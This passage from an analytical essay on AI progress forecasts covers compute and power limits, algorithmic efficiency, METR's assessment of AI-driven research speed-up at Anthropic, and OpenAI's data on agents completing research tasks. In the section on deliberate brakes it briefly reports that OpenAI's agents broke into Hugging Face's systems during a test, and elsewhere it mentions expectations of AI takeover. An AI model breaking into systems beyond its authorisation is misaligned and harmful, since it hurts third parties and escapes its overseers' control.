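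Electricity supply could limit the growth of training runs. If the compute used in the largest run grows fourfold a year, and chips do 40% more work for the same electricity each year, the power that run needs grows about 2.9 times a year. If the largest run draws 100 megawatts today, the largest run three years from now would draw about 2,300 megawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, so companies have to order them long before they know whether the next model will earn the money back.

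So far revenue has grown quickly enough to support this. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd adds up the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8 times in the part of 2026 that he covers. Todd attributes this increase in the growth rate to Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic has been growing about ten times a year, and OpenAI three to four times.

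The total's growth can speed up in this way even if neither company's does. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. Continued growth at that pace then depends on the faster company, and tenfold growth can't last long. At that rate, a company with revenue of $50 billion would overtake the world's annual output in less than four years.

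There is probably enough money for another year or two of rapid growth in compute. After that, either AI has to make the economy much larger or spending has to slow down.

### Better methods and more data

Companies can also improve algorithmic efficiency, which means getting more out of the compute they have. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. At that rate, efficiency grows about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Over three years, the low figure gives a total gain of about 6 times and the high figure about 150 times.

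Estimates of how much compute better algorithms save vary widely, partly because a new method may save a lot of compute in a large model and hardly any in a small one. The estimate then depends on the model size at which researchers compare the methods. It is also hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data, since both let a company reach the same loss with less compute.

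Recent evidence, most of it from inside the AI companies, suggests that efficiency matters more than it used to. In a comment that Mowshowitz reprints, a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus gives his personal view that efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Tom's Hardware describes a test in which Anthropic asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic reported these figures itself, and nobody has audited them. They don't mean that real training became 52 times cheaper, because engineers will already have made the easy improvements to code they use every day.

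Data could run short sooner than compute. In 2024 Epoch AI's researchers estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public text written by people, and expected companies to have used all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032. Companies can also train on the same text several times, add images and video, or have models write new problems and solutions. Training on problems written by models works best when a program can check the solutions, which is another reason to expect faster progress in programming and mathematics than in fields like management. METR saw no sign at Anthropic that a lack of data would prevent further progress in the next twelve months.

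### Reinforcement learning and compute at the time of use

Reinforcement learning helped create the reasoning models that began to appear in 2024. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) dates the idea at OpenAI to mid-2023, when a project called RLSlow gave him confidence that the company could train such models on a larger scale.

At first, compute for reinforcement learning could grow much faster than total compute, because companies were using so little of their compute for it. Suppose total compute grows fourfold a year and the share used for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 10% and then to 50%. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 40-fold in the first year and 20-fold in the second. After that it can only grow about fourfold a year, because hardly any compute is left to move over from other kinds of training.

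For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* expected growth in time horizons to slow in 2026 or 2027. In comments on the forum LessWrong (*dprkay's Shortform*), dprkay (2026) thinks the share is now very high and may be impossible to double again. But the time horizons METR reported in November, for models released as late as September, were still doubling about every 3.6 months. If companies have used up this source of growth, either the slowdown has not yet shown up in released models or another source has replaced it.

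A company can also spend more compute when someone uses the model, by letting it reason for longer or try several times. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts and a program can recognise a correct answer, the model will succeed 65% of the time with ten attempts, 88% with twenty and 98.5% with forty. Beyond ten attempts, each doubling adds less than the one before. Without a reliable way to recognise the correct answer, extra attempts may not help.

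Heavy use of AI by researchers is already expensive. dprkay estimates from an OpenAI chart that a researcher there at the 90th percentile of use was spending $7,500 a day on AI by mid-August, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. OpenAI's real cost may be only a tenth of that, or $750, if the chart uses customer prices. Even then, five more doublings would bring the cost to $24,000 a day for each such researcher.

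### What OpenAI's perplexity data add

The perplexity figures that OpenAI published in November help separate pretraining from everything that comes later. OpenAI gives them as log-perplexity, which is the same as the loss. GPT-4's loss is 0.91, and a later model that produced striking results in mathematics has a loss of 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these correspond to perplexities of about 2.5 and 2.1.

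*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate.

The slow early decline fits the view that most of the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 came from later training and longer reasoning. Pretraining may still have been important. OpenAI argues that later training brings out abilities a model already has, and that reasoning models became worth building only once GPT-4 could reason in steps. If the two kinds of training multiply each other's effects, nobody can attribute a fixed percentage of the progress to each.

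According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and this could have distorted the curve. If the new tokenizer divides the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token contains more information, so a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 1.01 instead of 0.91. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, models between 2023 and 2025 improved more than the flat part of the curve suggests.

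The tokenizer switch wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026, unless OpenAI switched again. But OpenAI measured the loss on a fairly small amount of its own code, so newer models could also have an advantage if they trained on more similar code. Microsoft has since tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same data with the same tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This lets outsiders compare OpenAI with a second company, but it doesn't confirm the shape of OpenAI's curve.

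Nobody knows the irreducible error of this data either. If it is zero, going from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 16% of the reducible error. If it is 0.5, the same drop removed 37%, and if it is 0.7, 71%. OpenAI points out that progress in perplexity will appear to slow as models approach this limit, while each small gain means more. The point is reasonable, but this effect makes the measure harder to use in a forecast, because a flattening curve could mean either that progress is ending or that the limit is close.

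OpenAI expects more "transformative capabilities" when the loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but says it doesn't know what they will be. At the recent rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months. OpenAI credits the acceleration of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

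### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR came to a different conclusion about how much AI contributes at Anthropic. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), an episode of a podcast about AI risk, Rodriguez explains that Anthropic had set a warning threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of research progress in one. In August the company said it hadn't reached this point and invited METR to check.

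METR had reason to ask for better evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) had agreed with an earlier Anthropic report's conclusion about the automation of research but found that the report didn't adequately support it. METR criticised a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

This time METR's researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys and internal analyses. They also interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. METR then submitted a report of about a hundred pages, and Anthropic could remove anything in it that wasn't already public.

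METR estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast by comparing how quickly the models' scores on Anthropic's capability index rose before and after October 2025. From the chart, dprkay puts the later rate at about 29 points a year, which would make the earlier one about 15.

METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 accounts only for random error and assumes the method of analysis is right, but the result depends heavily on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's own range of plausible figures was about 1.3 to 3.

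The newest models also strongly affect the result because they lie at the end of the trend line. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that Anthropic hadn't released, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4 and which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 in a document published with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

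METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The AI Futures Project used this figure when it moved its forecast to 2027. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The public evidence for the 80% is weak. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff gave them with little thought and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

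Both figures could still be right. Suppose a project spends half its time on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half waiting for experiments to finish. The project then takes 1/2 + 1/24 of the original time, so it goes only 1.85 times as fast.

Similarly, Anthropic's staff had reported in the spring that Mythos made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated the actual speedup at about 1.55 times, with low confidence. It suggested that employees who had considered the question carefully would also give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

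Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculated that if the new code were as good and as concise as the old, the increase would mean researchers were more than twice as productive under every model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

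A standard economic formula, in which research output is code^*s* × other work^(1 − *s*), gives the same result. If code has a weight *s* of one third, eight times the code and the same amount of other work double the output. But if only half of the extra code is useful, output rises only about 1.6 times. The calculation therefore depends on the quality of the code, which the number of lines doesn't measure.

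METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

In the statement that ETV Bharat reprinted, Anthropic co-founder McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR acknowledged that the redactions make the public rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. The redacted evidence may well support the 80% figure, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes some disagreements within METR's own team.

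### Other explanations for the acceleration

Alternatively, Anthropic may have sped up for the same reason as OpenAI, only later. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, that the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. OpenAI's models produced that change. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled.

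Nobody thinks AI assistants caused the first of these, because the assistants of 2024 weren't good enough. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's acceleration could simply be what happens when a company begins large-scale reinforcement learning. This would help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, and it fits METR's view that causes other than AI assistants were important at the start.

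Rodriguez answers explanations of this kind by arguing that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. This is a good argument against one-time causes, but it is less convincing against reinforcement learning, since OpenAI's faster pace also lasted well after 2024. METR's researchers had seen Anthropic's records on reinforcement learning and still gave AI most of the credit. That counts against nostalgebraist's view, but their reasons are among the things Anthropic removed.

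Another possibility is that much of the apparent acceleration was a single jump at Mythos. A jump alone doesn't fit the data on internal models, but dprkay tried several versions of METR's chart and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits quite well, or 1.69 times if the faster progress begins ten weeks later. If this explanation is right, progress still sped up, but by less than it would seem without the jump.

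dprkay also mentions inputs that have nothing to do with AI's help. The number of researchers may be growing 1.5 to 2 times a year, and two of the eleven employees whom METR quotes named hiring as the most important cause or one of the two most important. One researcher's preferred explanation appears in the public report only as a blacked-out "non-AI factor". None of this shows that METR's 80% is wrong, but a range from perhaps a third to nearly all of the acceleration seems easier to defend than a single figure.

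The next year should help show why Anthropic's pace of improvement rose. If AI is responsible, the pace should rise again as better models do more of the research, but if Anthropic merely caught up with OpenAI's methods, the pace should stay about the same or fall.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI can speed up research without starting a runaway process. If AI assistants make research 1.7 times as fast and never get better at it, progress will be faster but won't keep accelerating. An intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to speed up research by more than enough to make up for the next improvement being harder to find.

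Suppose that the latest doubling of algorithmic efficiency took twelve months, and that each new doubling requires 25% more research than the one before, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. If each doubling also makes research 50% faster, the next one takes:

12 × 1.25 / 1.5 = 10 months

The doublings after that take 8.3 months, 6.9 months and so on. If nothing else limited progress, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into the next five years. But if each doubling makes research only 10% faster, the next takes 13.6 months and the one after that 15.5, so the loop helps but progress still slows.

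METR's estimate doesn't settle which case applies, because it describes how fast research is going now, not how the next improvement will change that speed. METR did see signs that some growth rates had recently risen again. Employees told its researchers that AI mostly assisted people and rarely contributed entirely by itself, though there were signs that this would soon change. Published estimates of Anthropic's speed-up have also risen, from at least 1.5 in the documentation for Opus 5.5 in September to 1.9 in November. But these estimates share much of their data, and some of the increase comes from measuring unreleased models, so they are weak evidence that the loop is getting stronger.

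A shortage of compute for experiments could stop the loop. Thousands of AI researchers could propose far more experiments than a company has chips to run. The supply of chips would then soon limit the pace of research, unless the models also became much better at choosing which experiments to run. METR saw no sign of such a limit for the next twelve months, though it wasn't confident.

Pachocki, writing for OpenAI, thinks sudden progress is possible because he has seen it in mathematics. OpenAI gave its models open problems for more than a year before a new model began to solve them one after another. He could imagine a similar wave of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027. He concedes that research on neural networks relies more on experiments than mathematics does, but adds that people in the field have often missed simple ideas for years.

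The comparison with mathematics is only partly convincing. A mathematician can check a proof without building anything, whereas an AI idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and finding out may take weeks and a lot of compute. If AI mainly finds simple ideas that people have overlooked, those ideas could run out, and progress would slow again after a rapid year. This possibility matters less for 2027 forecasts than for 2030 forecasts, because AI that speeds up AI research can produce one very fast year even if the effect later weakens.

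### Deliberate brakes

People can also decide to slow down. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "critical" level on the company's cybersecurity risk scale. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that the company then temporarily slowed its scaling to improve its safeguards. It paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks as part of this slowdown.

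OpenAI nevertheless released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Three days later Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on shared safety standards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace the same month. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not.

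These statements have so far done little to slow development. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the old rate in October, a month after Amodei's appeal. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic told investors, in the documents for its share sale, that the appeal "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". The company had earlier said that it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would only change who was ahead. Every other company can make the same argument, so a long slowdown probably requires either a way to check on competitors or governments that impose the slowdown.

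Pachocki has proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they can better understand and monitor their models. Such a limit would restrain pretraining but would do less to restrain reinforcement learning, which can lengthen time horizons even when perplexity hardly changes. Companies would also need a common test for measuring perplexity.

The longer a pause lasts, the more it changes a forecast. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a two-week pause reduces the horizon on a given later date by about 9%, far too little to notice in METR's data. A six-month pause reduces it by more than two thirds. A year at half speed has the same effect as a six-month pause, if progress then resumes at the old pace. Progress may resume faster if researchers keep developing ideas and companies keep installing chips in the meantime.

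Anthropic's three unreleased models didn't appear on public charts, but its staff were already using such models in their research. If companies stop releasing their best models, public measurements could level off while progress inside the companies continues. A flat chart in 2027 would then be poor evidence that the technology had reached a limit.

Many of the boldest forecasts, including that of the AI Futures Project, assume that nobody slows development by much. A reader who wants to know what will actually happen has to add the chance that somebody does. Suppose that a forecaster gives some milestone a 50% chance by the end of 2028 without a major slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and thinks that a major slowdown is 30% likely. The overall forecast is then:

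0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% = 41%

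## Whether test results carry over to real work

Even if nobody slows development and test scores keep rising, predictions about skilled work depend on the argument's fourth premise, that test results carry over to real tasks. Outsiders could hardly check this until September 2026, when OpenAI began to publish how often its coding agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. AI research should be a favourable case because the work happens on computers, the staff know the tools better than almost anyone, and they can spend thousands of dollars a day on them. If agents struggle there, forecasts about law or accounting look doubtful, though success wouldn't show that agents can do those jobs too.

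### OpenAI's record of real tasks

For the study it published on 6 September, OpenAI had an AI system classify tasks that its researchers had given to agents. The system sorted the tasks by how long each would probably have taken a person and looked for evidence of how each had turned out. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can shift the result. If 40 tasks out of 100 clearly succeed, 47 clearly fail and 13 are unclear, the published success rate would be 40/87, or 46%, but the true rate could be anything from 40% to 53%.

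Success rates generally rose from January to July, but a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The second study, published on 18 November, reports how often agents succeed on their own. OpenAI found that between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

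Results vary widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. The table combines OpenAI's breakdown with further figures from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* and from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). The broad categories (communication, analysis and research infrastructure) may overlap with the narrower ones.

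| Kind of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models for users | 25% |

The lowest rate is for a kind of programming, the field where benchmark scores have risen most. So good results on programming tests don't carry over equally even to all kinds of programming.

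According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. In principle this effect could be large. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on one kind of programming task. If researchers at first delegate only the programming and later make monitoring 39% of what they delegate, the average success rate rises from 25% to 46%.

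A shift that extreme is unlikely, but the September study contains a hint of a smaller one. Between January and August, researchers' use of agents grew notably for technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work agents do best. But OpenAI also saw researchers delegate more high-level work. If they now give agents harder tasks of the same length, the agents have improved more than the averages suggest. The rise since March is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

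### How researchers use the agents

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the classifier. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted less in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions went instead. Researchers seem to have found that an agent could answer questions they used to bring to a colleague, as the 72% success rate on technical questions would suggest.

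At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's agent use would have cost just over $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. By then each researcher's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May.

An agent-workday measures how long a program runs, not what it achieves, so this figure does not mean that every researcher has gained nearly six colleagues. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham, 2026) compares research to picking apples from a tree. An agent picks the apples within its reach, and a second agent of the same kind can mostly reach only the same ones. Two agents may therefore achieve less than two people, even if one agent achieves as much as one person. On a very loose reading of the evidence, Cunningham thought in March that agents could advance optimisation problems, such as making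 code faster, by about as much as a month of professional effort before they needed a stronger model or better supporting software.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team's output is proportional to its headcount, the first answer implies that 60 people with agents produce as much as 100 without them, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The choice was hypothetical, but this gain is far smaller than the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls.

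Such judgements can be badly wrong. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of the time, yet afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about how they affect programmers' speed in 2026, but people may still misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

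People still supply most of the ideas. Researchers in pretraining credited every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. TechRadar adds that agents remain weak at planning experiments and that finished-looking work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to fix.

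### Naam's comparison

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that these data contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. From the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, he calculates that METR's benchmark would show horizons of nearly nine hours for OpenAI and just over six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the real ones. The original AI 2027 scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

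The figure for Google comes from a chart that the company released with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam says the chart resembles OpenAI's, but it covers only one period, so it can show a gap but not whether the gap is growing. Google's safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concludes that AI has automated some components of the company's AI research but has not significantly accelerated it from end to end. METR did find a large acceleration at Anthropic, but Naam's comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

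A constant 33-fold gap between the benchmark and real tasks would only delay the forecasts. That gap is about five doublings, so if the horizon on real tasks followed METR's latest trend of doubling every 3.6 months, it would be about a year and a half behind the benchmark. Naam's stronger objection is that the gap has been widening since June, because OpenAI's real 80% horizon has grown so slowly.

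Naam raised OpenAI's success rates because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and the tools agents rely on sometimes fail. He says that other reasonable allowances would not change his conclusions much.

But an 80% threshold is very sensitive to such failures. If one real task in five were impossible, no model could score above 80%, even on tasks that take a minute. If only one in ten is impossible, dividing OpenAI's October success rates by 0.9 gives the rates on the possible tasks. A logistic curve through the two uncorrected rates, 46% and 35%, has an 80% horizon of 17 minutes. Correcting the rates raises that horizon to 28 minutes. The 50% horizon rises proportionally less, from 2 hours 21 minutes to 3 hours 12 minutes. Naam was right to make an adjustment, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how large it should be.

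### Experts and strangers

Part of the gap arises because the two measures use different people's time. Suppose the engineer who wrote a program could fix a bug in it in 20 minutes. A skilled programmer new to the program might need three hours, mostly to learn how it fits together. If an agent fixes the bug, that counts as a three-hour task on a benchmark based on the newcomer's time, but as a 20-minute task at a company that goes by its own engineer's time.

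In its original 2025 study of time horizons, METR compared contractors with the staff who maintained its software on a few problems from that software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Naam mentions an estimate of up to ten times. If OpenAI's and Google's task lengths refer to people who know the work well, dividing the gaps of 33 and 41 by METR's range leaves the benchmark about two to eight times too high.

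That condition may not hold. In September, OpenAI described task length only as the estimated time "a human" would take, which could mean a researcher on the project or any competent programmer. Both sides of the comparison also rely on estimates. OpenAI uses a classifier to estimate its times, and METR had to estimate most of the times for its longest tasks.

Whether to compare an agent with a newcomer or an experienced worker depends on the question. A firm that wants to hire a contractor for an unfamiliar program should compare the agent with a newcomer. But a forecast that AI will take over research at OpenAI concerns people who have worked there for years, so Naam's shorter horizons are more relevant to it. Agents can also learn about a project by reading its documents and code, and if they get better at this, the advantage of experienced staff will shrink.

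The choice of tasks differs too. Lee points out that the goal of a real task may change partway through, and that colleagues may disagree about whether someone did it well. OpenAI's data probably include more such tasks than benchmarks do, but only the ones researchers chose to give to an agent. If researchers hold back tasks they expect an agent to fail, the success rate on all their work would be lower than the published figure.

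### How both sides can cite the same data

The logistic curve that METR uses for time horizons can connect OpenAI's figures with Naam's. It should pass through OpenAI's 46% at three hours, the middle of its two-to-four-hour band, and through Naam's 80% at 16 minutes:

(180/*h*)^*b* = 0.54/0.46 ≈ 1.17 and (16/*h*)^*b* = 0.20/0.80 = 0.25

*b* = ln(1.17/0.25) / ln(180/16) ≈ 0.64 and *h* ≈ 140 minutes

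The 50% horizon is therefore about 2 hours 20 minutes. At six hours, the middle of OpenAI's longer band, the same curve gives a success rate of 35%, as OpenAI reported. The fit is rough, because Naam adjusted his figure upwards and OpenAI's 46% has no such correction, but it suggests that the two accounts are compatible. The same results can support optimism, because agents complete about half of the tasks that take a person more than two hours, or skepticism, because agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about a quarter of an hour.

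The threshold affects the apparent rate of progress even more. Fitting one curve to OpenAI's two success rates for March and another to its two rates for October gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 minutes | 141 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon on real tasks grew more slowly than METR's latest benchmark trend, but faster than METR's original estimate of doubling every seven months. The 80% horizon hardly grew, which agrees with Naam. This seems to differ from METR's benchmark, where the two horizons have grown at similar rates. Agents got much better at long tasks but apparently only a little better at short ones, possibly because short tasks often fail due to a vague request or a broken tool, which a better model can't always fix.

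The 80% figures in this table are much less reliable than the 50% ones. They come from extending the curves to tasks of about 15 minutes, even though the shortest tasks in the two bands take two hours. Changes in what researchers delegated could also have affected the two bands differently. Still, the calculation shows why a forecast should state its success rate. Depending on the rate used, real-world horizons over the same seven months can fairly be described as doubling every five months or as barely growing.

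Success rates also matter for OpenAI's September claim to have an automated "research intern". The company defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On the curve above, an agent working alone has about an 18% chance of completing a task of three working days. The claim could still be true, since an intern gets help and the definition doesn't require success every time. But anyone who took it to mean that the agent can usually be left alone for three days would have been misled.

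People who see the same use of agents also disagree about where it leads. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about automating AI research, describes some observers who take it as a sign that full automation is on the way and others who regard it as a mundane extension of the software researchers already used. Opinions in November ranged very widely. Days before Naam published his article, Mowshowitz reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, expected very rapid progress and a potential takeover by AI within six to twelve months.

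### Research without an answer key

Even OpenAI's data cover mostly separate pieces of research, while a whole project requires someone to decide which pieces are worth doing. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test of whether agents can handle a whole project. It appeared in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also wrote *AI Snake Oil*. Their team asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers to write down the papers' main research questions, then gave leading agents those questions and thousands of dollars of computing credits. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers.

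The agents understood the questions, did the engineering and proposed approaches much like the authors' own. But they couldn't judge when they had solved a problem well enough, and the authors rejected the results for both papers. This weakness would hardly show on a benchmark, where a program checks the answer for the agent or the examiner. Two papers are a very small sample, and newer models have come out since. But METR also found clear weaknesses when it tested judgement in November, so the problem is probably not limited to these papers.

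### From successful tasks to finished work

An agent that succeeds half the time can still be useful, depending on how long people take to check its work. Suppose that a task takes a person three hours and that checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the person has to do the whole task. With a 46% success rate, the expected time is:

0.5 + 0.54 × 3 ≈ 2.1 hours

That saves almost a third of the time. Using the agent would save over 60% at the 79% success rate for monitoring, but only 8% at the 25% rate for the hardest kind of programming. If checking takes an hour and a half, using the agent at 46% success takes slightly longer than doing the task by hand. So agents can save a lot of time when people can check the work quickly, but almost none when they have to check it line by line.

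More activity doesn't necessarily lead to a proportional increase in finished work. In September OpenAI reported that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but it expected overall progress to increase by less than these measures. As agents take over some tasks, people spend more of their time on the tasks agents do worst, and those tasks delay the rest. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's available compute had also grown a lot, so the increase can't be credited to agents alone. A software company could face the same limits, because even if it writes code twice as fast, someone still has to decide what to build, test it and fix the problems users complain about.

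### AI as a normal technology

Richard Hanania, a political writer, separates the prediction that AI would improve very fast from the prediction that it would disrupt the economy, though people often merge the two. He thinks the first has clearly come true, which makes the lack of disruption more puzzling to him, and he asks where the growth and the job losses are. When a critic who writes as Mouthy Infidel replied by citing exponential trends in benchmarks, Hanania pointed to Naam's article as a sign that such charts can mislead.

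The lack of disruption would be hard to explain if a model could do a week of anyone's work, as its benchmark horizon might suggest. It is much less surprising if, as Naam's data indicate, agents fail at more than half of the three-hour tasks that researchers at an AI company give them.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a broader explanation. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that it changes the economy through the same slow process as earlier inventions. Companies have to turn a capability into reliable products, and then workers, customers and regulators have to adapt to them. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a talk at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan complained that people misread rising benchmark scores as a sign that agents are about to take everyone's jobs. He accepted that this might happen, but his research group studies the other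 factors that determine whether a firm can use an agent.

Many people who expect far greater change agree about the delay. OpenAI argued in *终结能力悬置*, a January 2026 report on closing the gap between what AI can do and how people use it, that innovation was outpacing adoption. It compared AI with steam engines and semiconductors, whose biggest economic gains came from everyday use at scale, not from invention alone. Electric motors are another example. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing the steam engine with one large motor. The large gains came decades later, when they rebuilt factories around many small motors.

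So even if Hanania is right that the growth is missing, that is only weak evidence against the prediction that AI will become much more capable. But slow adoption also counts against predictions that AI will transform the economy by 2028. Someone who uses it to explain the small effects of today's models should expect the next models to be adopted slowly too, unless something makes them easier to adopt. A sufficiently capable agent might be easier to adopt because it could fit into an existing job the way a new employee does, so firms wouldn't need to reorganise around it. It would have to handle vague requests and changing goals, which agents now do badly. Anyone who appeals to slow adoption should also say how long it might last, because otherwise no economic result could count against the forecast.

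AI research itself may be an exception, because recursive self-improvement needs only a few companies to use their own models, and those companies adopt new models at once. Narayanan accepts that it could cause an abrupt change after which his view of AI as a normal technology no longer holds. He doesn't think it would put everyone out of work overnight, because no laboratory milestone can do that by itself. For example, a company could have an automated AI researcher while hospitals were still testing whether they could trust the previous year's model with patient records.

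## How earlier predictions turned out

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of their deadlines have passed. Critics of today's forecasts point to decades of failed predictions, while forecasters such as Todd reply that recent predictions have mostly been too cautious. Both sides can cite real cases, so how accurate the predictions look overall depends on how one scores them.

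### How to score a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone isn't enough. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days in a town could say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones:

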